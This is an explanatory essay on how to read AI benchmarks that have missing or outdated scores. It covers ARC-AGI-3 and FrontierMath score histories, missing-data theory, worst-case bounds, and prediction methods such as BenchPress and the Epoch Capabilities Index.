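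The saturation index can give odd results. By this measure, ARC-AGI-3 was most saturated at its launch in March 2026, when all four frontier scores were below 0.4%. If each of the 55 games in its main test set counts as one task, those scores give an index of about 0.97. By late July, the best score was 30% and the fifth best was still under 1%, which gives about 0.05. The top five scores in ARC Prize's November table, all above 97%, give about 0.82.

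Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks, and 29 scored 0.7 or above, including 14 at 0.9 or above. The often-quoted finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated comes from this count, but some of the 29 may only have stagnated. The count also depends on the effective size. With the full 500 tasks instead of the square root, the two examples above would score 0.05 and 0.02, both in the low range. When Akhtar and colleagues made that change for all 60 benchmarks, the ranking stayed much the same (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks kept their category.

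Their choice of benchmarks matters more for the question of missing scores. They included only benchmarks with reasonably current leaderboard data and several tested models, which ruled out BIG-Bench, for example. Most candidates taken from developers' reports also had to appear in at least five of those reports. The "nearly half" figure therefore applies only to benchmarks that people still report. Including benchmarks that developers abandoned after solving them would raise the share, and including those nobody ever adopted could move it either way.

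The same selection affects the findings about age and popularity. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, a trend that was not statistically significant. If solved benchmarks tend to lose their leaderboards, the sample leaves out some old benchmarks that were solved, and the true effect of age is probably larger. After accounting for age, how often developers reported a benchmark made no clear difference to saturation, but the sample contains mostly popular benchmarks, so it can't show what happens to neglected ones.

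A finding that a benchmark is unsaturated can go out of date, even if it was measured properly. Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI, presumably the original 2019 version, as a benchmark that had stayed unsaturated despite long exposure. In ARC Prize's November table, ten entries share the top score of 98.5% on that version, which makes the index exactly 1.

### ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% to 99.9%

Quoting an old low score as if it were current is a different mistake from assuming that a missing score means a model failed. The old score comes from an actual test of frontier models, but those models are no longer at the frontier.

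AI scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from near zero to nearly perfect in just over five months. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) launched the benchmark on 25 March and reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI. The 0.26% was GPT-5.4's score, and The Decoder lists the others as 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.00% for Grok-4.20.

The gap between models and humans was smaller than it looked. The human score of 100% means that people solved every game, while a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with the median person who completed the same level. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester would score about 48% on the public games by that measure. The models still scored far below that.

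| Date in 2026 | Model with a new high score | ARC-AGI-3 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | Original prompt |
| 1 May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Original prompt |
| Between May and July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Revised prompt |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard harness |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | High effort only |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard harness |
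| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |

The test conditions changed over time, mostly in the models' favour. Around the time it tested Opus 4.8, ARC Prize rewrote its default prompt to invite models to carry notes forward from one move to the next. It did not retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000, according to a copy of its announcement, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Their scores, all below 0.5%, therefore come from the old prompt. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that the testing window was too short to run ARC-AGI-3 at maximum effort, so Opus 5's best possible score in July is unknown.

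The largest dispute was about memory. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning traces from the two models. This prompted OpenAI to look at GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, which led it to object that the standard harness discards the model's reasoning. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, replied that harnesses built for ARC-AGI-3 are not allowed but that general settings available to every customer are fair.

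Most of the rise came from better models rather than better conditions, since OpenAI's best score went from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September within the standard harness alone. With its reasoning preserved, Astra at maximum effort also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize, which designed the benchmark, had expected models to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games they could solve.

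Some of the improvement may be specific to this kind of game. Opus 5 was developed after the format became public, and The Decoder suggests that Anthropic could have trained it on similar puzzles, though there is no evidence that it saw the actual tasks. On Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 was statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. ARC Prize believes that something similar happened with its two older benchmarks. Its technical paper reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct numbering of ARC-AGI's colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. Astra's score of 99.9% therefore shows that ARC-AGI-3 is no longer hard for it, but is weaker evidence of how it would do on other unfamiliar games.

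A benchmark's listed saturation status can become outdated as new scores come in. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3*, an entry in a database of benchmarks, gives the saturation status as "No", based on five tested models, but ARC Prize's November table has six entries above 95%. The "No" would still be accurate if it were dated and accompanied by a list of the models tested.

### FrontierMath Tier 4: from three problems to all but one

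FrontierMath Tier 4 has a longer history, which is harder to interpret because the benchmark changed. Epoch AI launched it in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, two of them public. *Import AI 420* (Clark, 2025) reports that on 11 July every model tested scored in the single digits. Models had solved only three of the problems, and in those cases they had simplified the problem with correct but unjustified assumptions. Ken Ono, a mathematician who worked on the benchmark, said that he and his colleagues could barely solve some of the problems themselves.

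By October GPT-5 Pro held the record, having solved six of the 48 private problems (13%), and at least one model had solved each of nine problems. In November Epoch AI raised the text limit tenfold because models were increasingly reaching it. Gemini 3 Pro then scored 19%, with three problems marked wrong after repeated API errors. In early 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%.

All these scores are from version 1 of the benchmark. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. Version 2, released on 12 June, corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and dropped 7, leaving 41 private problems in that tier.

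The next recorded scores are from OpenAI's September launch table for GPT-6 Astra, where OpenAI used version 2. The table lists 73.2% for Claude Opus 5, 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 87.8% for both Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and 97.6% for Astra, which solved 40 of 41 problems.

Progress accounts for only part of the rise from 38% to 97.6%, because the benchmark originally contained 19 faulty problems. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% by solving 18 of 48 private problems. If all the faulty problems were in that private set and impossible to get right, it solved 18 of the 29 valid ones, or 62%. That is an upper estimate, since models sometimes match the expected answer to a faulty problem. The errors probably explain part of the benchmark's reputation for difficulty in early 2026, but only a run of GPT-5.4 Pro on version 2 would show how much.

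Leaked answers are a less likely explanation for the high scores. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in version 1, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen (55%) than on those it had (25%), though the difference could be due to chance. Astra missed only one problem overall, so it missed at most one of those Epoch AI held back.

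Someone who cited the single-digit scores of July 2025 in September 2026 would have been wrong by about 90 points. Scores on FrontierMath's first version had already risen quickly. Clark recalls that the best models scored 2% when it launched in November 2024, and that OpenAI's o3 reached 25% the following month.

### Gaps that someone later filled

The clearest way to test whether a missing score indicates difficulty would be to find a benchmark that had no frontier scores for a year or more before somebody ran a current model on it. Well-documented examples are scarce because people rarely return to abandoned benchmarks. But people have eventually filled in scores for some obscure tests and single missing entries, and the models did well in some cases and poorly in others.

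OpenScore String Quartets is an obscure test of how accurately a model turns printed sheet music into machine-readable notation. OpenAI's launch table gives Astra 0.84 out of 1 and has no result for any Claude or Gemini model. GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier, scored 0.19. Before Astra's result appeared, someone who knew only Sol's score would have called the task hard and taken the missing results for rival models as confirmation.

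OpenAI's new version of ExploitBench proved hard for Astra. The original test asks models to turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100% on it. OpenAI worried that models might have seen those flaws in training, so it built the new version from flaws discovered between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on this version. A reader who assumed, before the new score was reported, that it would resemble the published one would have been badly wrong. The 39.0% is evidence of difficulty for Astra because it comes from an actual run.

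Of the 38 entries in ARC Prize's table, 19 have no ARC-AGI-3 score. Among those that do, six are above 95%, ten are below 11% and three are in between. Models without a score have been followed by both high-scoring and low-scoring models from the same developer. Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 had no score when they came out in June and September, and Fable 5.2 then scored 97.7% in November. DeepSeek's V4 Flash and V4 Pro had no score in the summer, and the next DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, scored 3.3% in September.

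At least one of these gaps initially had nothing to do with ability. ARC Prize requires every company whose models it tests to agree not to retain its private tasks, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize refused to run Fable 5 under Anthropic's retention terms. The table now has Fable 5's scores on the two older ARC-AGI benchmarks, so those terms may not fully explain why its ARC-AGI-3 entry stayed empty. Fable 5.2's result also doesn't prove that Fable 5 would have done well in June. Fable 5 was level with Opus 5 on Witness, and Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, so a middling score is at least as plausible as a high one.

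A score on a related benchmark is usually more informative than a missing score, but it can also mislead. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored similarly on ARC-AGI-2, at 83.9% and 81.7%, but they scored 72.4% and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Statistical estimates that draw on many benchmarks can be more accurate than a comparison with one related benchmark.

### What to do with a benchmark that has no recent scores

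1. Name the models and the date. "Is this benchmark hard?" has no answer until it becomes, for example, "Is it hard for the leading models of December 2026?"
2. Search for current scores under other names, versions and settings, including on leaderboards and in rivals' launch tables.
3. If a current model has a score, check the harness, the limits on text and time, the number of failed requests and any reports of faulty tasks. A low score that survives these checks is evidence that the benchmark is hard for that model.
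4. If there are only old scores, attach them to the models that earned them. Scores near the ceiling suggest that current models would also do well. Low ones leave the matter open, and the older they are, the less they say.
5. If there are no scores at all, look for a stated reason. Treat the silence as a sign of poor results only if developers used to report the benchmark regularly, several stopped together, their last scores were well below the ceiling and no shared innocent reason is apparent.
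6. If the tasks are available, run a current model on a random sample. Fifty tasks give a margin of error of about 8 points for a score near 10% or 90%, which is plenty to tell a solved benchmark from an unsolved one.
7. If that is impossible, record the difficulty for current models as unknown.

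## Bounding and estimating an unpublished score

A reader can always safely record a missing score as unknown, but often has enough information to work out the range it must lie in or to estimate it from other scores. Either method can give badly wrong results if the reader misjudges why the score is missing.

### Three classes of missing data

In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin sorted missing data into three classes, according to what determines whether a value is missing.

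Scores are missing completely at random if the chance that a score is missing does not depend on the model, the benchmark or the score itself. This would happen if a tester could afford half of the possible runs and picked them by lottery. The published scores are then a fair sample of all the scores, so their average needs no correction.

Scores are called "missing at random", somewhat misleadingly, if the chance of a gap depends only on observable facts. Suppose a tester skips expensive models, and prices are public. Expensive models may well score higher, in which case a plain average of the published scores would be too low. But among models with the same price, the tested ones are on average no better or worse than the untested ones, so a reader can correct the average for price.

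Scores are missing not at random if the chance that a score is missing depends on the score itself, even after accounting for everything observed. This happens, for example, when a developer runs a benchmark, gets 41%, and leaves the result out of the launch table because of that score.

The class of missingness depends on what the developer knew when it decided not to report the score. A developer that drops a benchmark because its previous model publicly scored 100% is acting on observed information, so the new score is missing at random. If it drops the benchmark after seeing the new model's result, the score is missing not at random, whether the result was embarrassingly low or too high to be interesting.

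Even gaps that seem harmless can be hard to classify. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) applies Rubin's classes to single test answers, and counts answers lost to slow connections, rate limits and safety refusals as missing completely at random. That is reasonable for slow connections but doubtful for refusals, because models refuse some kinds of question far more than others. To simulate answers missing not at random, the paper hides every wrong answer to some of the questions. The visible answers to those questions are then all correct, so they average 100% however weak the models are.

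### Why the published scores cannot settle the class

Suppose a developer has published scores on six of ten benchmarks, averaging 80. It may have skipped the other four to save money, and the model would have averaged 80 on those too. Or it may have run all ten and hidden four results that averaged 30. The published table is the same in both cases, so no analysis of it can distinguish them.

The average over all ten benchmarks is 0.6 times the average of the published scores plus 0.4 times the average of the missing ones. The table gives every number in that sum except the average of the missing scores. More published scores for other models would help estimate it only if this developer's gaps are like the others, which is in doubt.

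Published data can still rule out the simplest class, in which scores are missing completely at random. In the score matrix that Zeng and Papailiopoulos compiled, for example, popular models and popular benchmarks have far more scores than the rest. To tell the other two classes apart, someone has to obtain some of the missing scores, ideally by running the benchmarks for a random sample of them.

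### Bounds that need no assumption

The economist Charles Manski developed a way to draw conclusions from incomplete data without assuming anything about the missing part. The method is to fill the gaps with the worst possible values, then with the best possible ones, and report the range.

In the example, the six published scores add up to 480. If the model scored 0 on all four missing benchmarks, its average over the ten would be 480/10 = 48. If it scored 100 on all four, the average would be 880/10 = 88. The true average must lie between 48 and 88.

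The width of the range is the missing share multiplied by the length of the scale, here 0.4 × 100 = 40 points. It doesn't depend on the published scores, so the range is informative only if few scores are missing.

| Benchmarks reported, out of ten | Range for the full average if the reported average is 80 | Range if no omitted score exceeds 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 72 to 82 | 72 to 80 |
| 6 | 48 to 88 | 48 to 80 |
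| 3 | 24 to 94 | 24 to 80 |
| 1 | 8 to 98 | 8 to 80 |

More than 90% of entries in Microsoft's full matrix are empty, so the range for a typical model there would cover more than 90 points. For a single missing score, the range is the whole scale.

Assumptions about the omitted scores narrow the range. The last column shows the range if no omitted score exceeds 80, the average of the reported ones. With six reported benchmarks, that range is 48 to 80. A stronger assumption is that every omitted score is below the lowest reported one. If the lowest reported score is 65, the upper limit falls to 74. Both assumptions are sensible if the developer hides its worst results, but both fail if it dropped some benchmarks because its models had already solved them.

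The lower limit can change too, because random guessing scores about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options. If all four missing benchmarks are of that type, the lower limit rises from 48 to 58, provided the model would have answered the questions rather than refused.

A reader can also bound a single score by assuming that a company's stronger models never do worse than its weaker ones. This helps only when the neighbouring scores are close together. For example, Claude Fable 5 has no score on ARC-AGI-3. The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% and the later Fable 5.2 scored 97.7%, so the assumption only places Fable 5 somewhere between the two.

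When the range is too wide, it can be more useful to ask how low the omitted scores would have to be to change a conclusion. Suppose a rival has published all ten scores and averages 74. If the four omitted scores average d points below the six reported ones, the first model's full average is 80 − 0.4d. Its lead disappears when d reaches 15, where the omitted scores average 65. Readers may not know d, but they can often judge whether 15 is plausible. Yang and Chen took the same approach when they calculated how many hidden model variants there could be without overturning a published lead. They credit the idea to the "file-drawer number" that Robert Rosenthal proposed in 1979, a count of how many unpublished failures it would take to overturn a research finding.

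### How BenchPress fills an empty entry

Anyone who needs a single figure has to predict it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos compiled their matrix for a prediction method called BenchPress. It fills every empty entry in five steps, using only the scores in the matrix and no information about how a model works or what a benchmark tests.

1. Transform the percentages. BenchPress replaces each score s with its logit, log(s / (100 − s)). A score of 50 becomes 0, 90 becomes 2.2 and 99 becomes 4.6. This stretches the ends of the scale, where a few points mean a lot: a model that goes from 90 to 99 makes only a tenth as many errors. Scores that are not percentages, such as ratings, stay as they are.
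2. Standardise each benchmark. BenchPress subtracts the benchmark's average and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. A value of 1 then means "one standard deviation better than the average model" on every benchmark.
3. Add the offsets. The first guess for an entry is the overall average, plus the amount by which the model tends to be above or below it, plus the same for the benchmark. Standardising has already set each benchmark's average to zero, so the model's offset does nearly all the work here.
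4. Add a correction for the particular pairing. BenchPress gives every model two numbers and every benchmark two numbers. It multiplies the model's first number by the benchmark's first, does the same with the second numbers, and adds the results. Because there are two numbers on each side, mathematicians call this a rank-2 correction.
5. Reverse steps 2 and 1 to get a percentage.

As a formula, the prediction after step 4 for model m on benchmark b is:

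prediction = overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + (u₁ × v₁ + u₂ × v₂)

where u₁ and u₂ belong to the model and v₁ and v₂ to the benchmark. To find these numbers, BenchPress holds the benchmarks' numbers fixed and calculates the models' numbers that best fit the known scores. Then it holds the models' numbers fixed, recalculates the benchmarks', and repeats. A small penalty on large values stops it from fitting noise, and it averages the results from ten random starting points.

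Suppose a model is one standard deviation above average on the benchmarks where it has scores. On the benchmark with the missing score, the average logit is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.8. Without the correction, the predicted logit is 0.4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, or a score of 77%. If the model's numbers are 0.5 and 0.6 and the benchmark's are 0.4 and 0.5, the correction is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. Adding it to the model's one standard deviation raises the predicted logit to 0.4 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.6, or a score of 83%.

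Zeng and Papailiopoulos settled on two numbers because predictions of hidden scores were most accurate with two and got worse with more. They also found that two factors explained more than 90% of the variation among models in each of the complete blocks of the matrix they examined. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems because the blocks are tiny. One has only four benchmarks, so four factors would explain all the variation, and another has only six models.

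The main factor looks like general capability. All 133 benchmarks in the filtered matrix load on it with the same sign, and the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, score highest on it. The other factor separates long-context and coding tests from web-search and competition-mathematics tests, and it doesn't rank models by strength.

### How accurate the predictions are

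To test BenchPress, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores, predicted them from all the remaining scores, and repeated this with different random selections. The median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 points when they used each benchmark's average as the prediction. Changing the harness alone can move a score by more than 5 points, so another method may not do much better on data this mixed.

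The predictions are better at comparing two models than at identifying the top models. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, the predictions ranked them correctly 92.1% of the time. But only 72.4% of the models in a benchmark's true top tenth were also in the predicted top tenth.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also looked for a small set of benchmarks that would predict all the others. With scores on GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, the median error over the whole matrix was 3.93 points. A cheaper set of five gave 4.55. These figures overstate the method's accuracy because the calculation counts the five known scores as predictions with zero error. Those scores could make up as much as 16% of the entries. If they do, 3.93 is roughly the 40th percentile of the errors on the hidden scores, and the median is higher. The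 researchers also picked the five benchmarks using the same matrix on which they measured the error.

The most realistic test imitates a new release. For each of 27 models from 2025, Zeng and Papailiopoulos fitted BenchPress only to models released earlier, revealed one, five or ten of the new model's scores, and predicted the rest. The revealed scores again count as zero error, which lowers the median error much more in this test. Claude Opus 4, for example, has 23 scores in the matrix. With ten revealed, its reported median error of 0.7 points is the second smallest of the 13 errors on predicted scores, because the other ten errors are zero. The effect is weakest for the three models with the most scores, and their errors are higher.

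| Scores revealed | Median of all 27 models | Gemini 2.5 Pro (65 scores) | GPT-5 (67 scores) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (79 scores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 | 7.1 | 14.0 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 4.83 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 2.57 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 5.7 |

It is therefore safer to expect an error of about 5 points after ten known scores than the headline 2.57. Estimates improve greatly between one known score and five in every column.

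### When predictions are unreliable

The typical error varied about fortyfold between models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 possible explanations, and eight held up for both of their measures of error. Predictions for a benchmark are worse if few models have scores on it, if those scores are widely spread, or if no other benchmark correlates closely with it. Predictions for a model are worse if it has few known scores, if no other model has a similar profile, or if the matrix contains only much older models. They are also worse for weaker models and for models that don't reason at length before answering.

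A benchmark or model helps the estimate when its scores move in the same way as the scores being estimated. Including other benchmarks on the same subject or other models from the same company in the matrix made no clear difference.

A high correlation between two benchmarks can be accidental when few models have scores on both. GDPval, a test of professional work, and WideSearch, a web-search test, have a correlation of 0.99, but this is based on only five frontier models. The strongest of the five tends to lead on everything, so almost any two benchmarks would look closely related.

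These findings imply that a score on a neglected or lapsed benchmark is hard to predict, because the benchmark has few scores and they belong to old models that have little in common with a current one. BenchPress still produces a prediction in such cases, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a second tool that estimates each prediction's likely error from these factors and from how much several prediction methods disagree. For the fifth of the predictions that the tool rated most reliable, the median error was only 1.83 points.

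Frontier models are also often stronger than any model in the matrix, which makes their scores harder to predict. Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared BenchPress with observational scaling laws, an earlier method that summarises each model's capability from a fixed set of standard benchmarks and uses that summary to predict its results on other tasks. BenchPress was more accurate on their matrix, with an error of 4.63 points against 5.94, but they consider the older method better suited to predicting a model that is stronger than all the others in the data.

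### Accuracy on scores that nobody published

Zeng and Papailiopoulos measured all these errors by hiding published scores at random and comparing BenchPress's predictions with them. This shows how well BenchPress would fill random gaps, but not how well it predicts scores that developers left out because they were bad.

The difference could be large. Suppose developers publish regardless of the result, and true scores are normally distributed around the predictions with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. The median error is then 4.6 points. Now suppose true scores have a standard deviation of about 10.5 points, but developers publish only the better half of them. Because BenchPress learns from the published half, its predictions are about 8 points above the average of all the scores. Hiding published scores at random and predicting them still gives a median error of about 4.6 points, but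 the scores that developers withheld are on average about 17 points below the predictions.

That is an extreme case. Most entries are empty for other reasons, such as cost or lack of interest, so the bias for a typical empty entry is probably much smaller. It is most likely to be large when a developer omits a benchmark it normally reports, which is also when a reader would most like an estimate. The tool that rates reliability doesn't solve this problem, because it also learned from published scores.

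Experiments on other kinds of data show how much worse predictions get when values are missing because of their own size. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues, 2026) presents MatrixFormer, a neural network that fills gaps in tables. The researchers tested it and eight other methods on 12 ordinary datasets, such as house prices and wine quality, and hid values in three ways that match Rubin's classes. Soft-Impute, in the table below, is related to BenchPress's method. Guessing the average of the hidden values every time would give an error of 1.

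| How the researchers hid the values | MatrixFormer | Soft-Impute |
|---|---|---|
| Completely at random | 0.689 | 0.694 |
| Depending on other, visible values | 0.826 | 0.917 |
| Depending on the hidden value itself | 1.536 | 2.187 |

The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated. Saha and colleagues divide each error by the spread of the hidden values, which inflates the error for values hidden because of their size, since these tend to lie close together. Benchmark scores may also behave differently from house prices. But every method they tested, except one that was already doing badly, did much worse on values hidden because of their size than on values hidden completely at random, so a better algorithm is unlikely to remove the problem.

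BenchPress can be tested directly because the matrix has grown. Its predictions for entries that were empty in May 2026 could be compared with the scores that had filled some of them by August. The direction of the errors would matter more than their size, because new scores mostly below the predictions would suggest that developers had been holding back poor results. The most useful entries would be those filled by independent testers, since a developer that publishes late is still choosing what to publish. The comparison would have to leave out scores that already existed in May but that the collectors had missed.

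No such comparison seems to have been published. Zeng and Papailiopoulos reran their evaluation on the August matrix, and the median error fell slightly, to 4.43 points. But they again hid known scores at random, so the rerun shows that the method still works on newer data but does not test it on the entries that had been empty in May.

The test of BenchPress on HELM data comes closer to what is needed. HELM's organisers run the benchmarks themselves, so a developer's wish to hide a poor result should have little effect on which scores exist. BenchPress had a median error of 2.87 points on this data, against 4.12 for predicting each benchmark's median. This is good evidence that the method doesn't depend on data skewed towards good results, although the improvement over predicting the median is modest.

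### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index places models and benchmarks on one common scale. Its purpose is to compare models that have taken different tests, but the same equation can estimate a missing score. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which funded the work. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b follows an S-shaped curve:

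score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. If capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. It is steep if the tasks are similarly hard and shallow if they range from easy to very hard.

In the paper, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, o3 has 2.51 and the original GPT-4 has 1.60. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.3 and a slope of 4, the equation predicts scores of 80% for GPT-5, 70% for o3 and 6% for GPT-4. The public index uses the same method but a different scale, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

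Ho and colleagues estimated each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty by finding the values that best fitted 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so they fixed the zero point at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense.

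The fit depends on models with scores on more than one benchmark. Suppose an old model has scores on benchmarks A and B, and a new model has scores on B and C. Their scores on B show how much better the new model is. The old model's score on A and the new model's score on C then show how much harder C is than A, although no model has a score on both. If no model linked two groups of benchmarks, one group could shift up or down the scale relative to the other without making the fit worse. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, partly to keep these links strong.

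On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the equation accounts for 81% of the variation on average. The equation was fitted to these same scores, so this is an easier test than predicting scores left out of the fit. The largest errors come from models with a speciality, which a single capability number can't represent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test with images. Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. An estimate of a Claude model's missing coding score from the index is therefore likely to be too low.

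### Benchmarks that almost no model can do

The index is least reliable for new, very hard benchmarks. When every model scores near zero, all the data lie on the flat bottom of the curve, where large changes in difficulty hardly affect the predicted score. Ho and colleagues warn that their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are very uncertain and probably too high.

Suppose the only score on a benchmark is GPT-5's 2%. Many combinations of slope and difficulty fit that score exactly. The table shows three of them and the score each predicts for a model with a capability of 3.2. On the trend Ho and colleagues found, the frontier would reach that capability about a year after GPT-5.

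| Slope | Difficulty that fits a score of 2% | Predicted score a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 6% |
| 4 | 3.6 | 16% |
| 8 | 3.1 | 62% |

The data give no reason to prefer 6% to 62%. A score of 0% is even less informative, since any sufficiently high difficulty fits it almost perfectly. In March 2026, when all the frontier scores on ARC-AGI-3 were below 0.4%, this method could not have usefully forecast the September scores. One model with a middling score would narrow the possibilities much more than ten more models near zero.

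### Epoch AI's answer to cherry-picking

An index built only from developers' published scores could be biased, because developers may cherry-pick what they report. Epoch AI acknowledges this risk for its index, so it adds its own test runs and scores from independent leaderboards, which are published whatever the result.

Epoch AI lists 14 benchmarks for which it uses scores reported by developers, and most of them are old tests, such as MMLU, GSM8K and WinoGrande, that are of little use for measuring frontier models. It takes scores for another 32, including Humanity's Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index, from outside leaderboards. For current models, omitting a poor result from a launch table therefore has little effect on the index if someone else runs the same test.

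Outside testing still leaves gaps, because somebody chooses which models to test. Independent testers may skip a model because it is expensive or hard to access, and some leaderboards accept results that developers submit. A model also needs at least four scores to enter the index, so the least tested models are left out. Outside testing also can't fix a problem that Epoch AI acknowledges: if a developer trains a model specifically for popular benchmarks, its scores are accurate but overstate what it can do elsewhere.

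### Predicting from correlations and from answers

*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) uses the same kind of matrix to estimate the correlations between benchmarks, then predicts a model's missing scores directly from them. For example, suppose two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.8 and a model's only known score is one standard deviation above average on the first. The best prediction for the second is then 0.8 standard deviations above average. The remaining uncertainty is √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 standard deviations, so even this strong a correlation removes only 40% of the original spread.

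In that paper's tests, low-rank completion, the family of methods that includes BenchPress, was not significantly better than this simple approach. Saha and colleagues found that the best method depended on how full the matrix was. They gave each method up to 15 selected scores for each new model and measured its error on the rest in standard deviations. On a complete matrix of MMLU subjects, the correlation method had an error of 0.271 and MatrixFormer 0.290. On an early version of the BenchPress matrix, which was two-thirds empty, the correlation method's error was 1.179, little better than guessing each benchmark's average, and MatrixFormer's was 0.907. These error figures are averages that give heavy weight to large misses, which a median error would not reflect.

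An overall score leaves out most of what happened in a test. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses models' actual answers. It addresses data that are sparse, meaning few models have taken a given benchmark, and unpaired, meaning different models have answered different questions. In the part of the Every Eval Ever collection that stores individual answers, 59% of model pairs have no benchmark in common.

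The method converts every question and every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares two models by how similar their answers are, giving the most weight to answers to similar questions, so it works even if the models were given no questions in common. This produces a map on which models that answer alike are close together. To predict a missing score, the method averages the benchmark scores of the five nearest models that have one.

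Helm and colleagues tested this on two datasets from which they had removed scores. On 45 models and 16 tasks from Every Eval Ever, low-rank completion had an average error of 9.6 points. Combining it with the new method reduced the error by 28%, to 6.9 points. On 93 models from HELM, the error fell only from 10.5 points to 10.0, which could be chance. When the researchers used only ten HELM models, it fell more, from 13.9 points to 12.0, so the answers seem to help most when scores are scarce.

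The method needs stored answers, which most leaderboards don't publish. Like the tests of BenchPress, these experiments removed scores at random. Helm and colleagues say that real gaps are different because they depend on the developer, the release date and how well people expect the model to do. They call accounting for this an important next step.

Their other results suggest a partial workaround for people who can run the model. When a model answered one question per task in the Every Eval Ever set, the map predicted its full scores with an average error of 7.0 points, compared with 22.4 for the raw result on that question. With eight questions per task, combining the map with the raw results gave an error of 5.0 points. These were mostly short question-and-answer tests, and eight attempts at day-long agent tasks would cost far more. But even a few fresh answers are measurements of the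 model itself, unaffected by what its developer chooses to publish.

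## What the gaps do to measurements of AI progress

People usually chart AI progress by plotting the best published score on a benchmark against time. Missing scores can make the best models look weaker than they are and make steady progress look like a plateau followed by a jump. Both effects appear on the Remote Labor Index, the test of real freelance projects, where the best published score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026.

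### The best published score is usually a lower bound

The best published score on a benchmark is normally a lower bound on what existing models can do under the same conditions. At least one model has already achieved that score, and testing others can raise the best score but can't lower it.

Testing conditions on the Remote Labor Index have changed a lot. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, one of the benchmark's two official leaderboards, gives the original spending limit as $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Claude Fable 5, whose text costs more. Each model also had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent criticised its work and sent it back for revision. Fable 5 scored 15.8% in that set-up, but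 it might not do as well with a $30 limit.

Many testing flaws lower a model's score, which is then still a valid lower bound on the model's ability but a less informative one. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's standing dropped significantly where testers counted its refusals as failures. Most scores in Anthropic's table for Claude Fable 5.2 were measured at the highest available effort, but the model's 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index comes from a lower setting and might have been higher with more effort.

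### When a published score is too high

The bound fails if the published score overstates what the model can do. Leaked answers can cause this, and may have inflated Mythos Preview's 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified.

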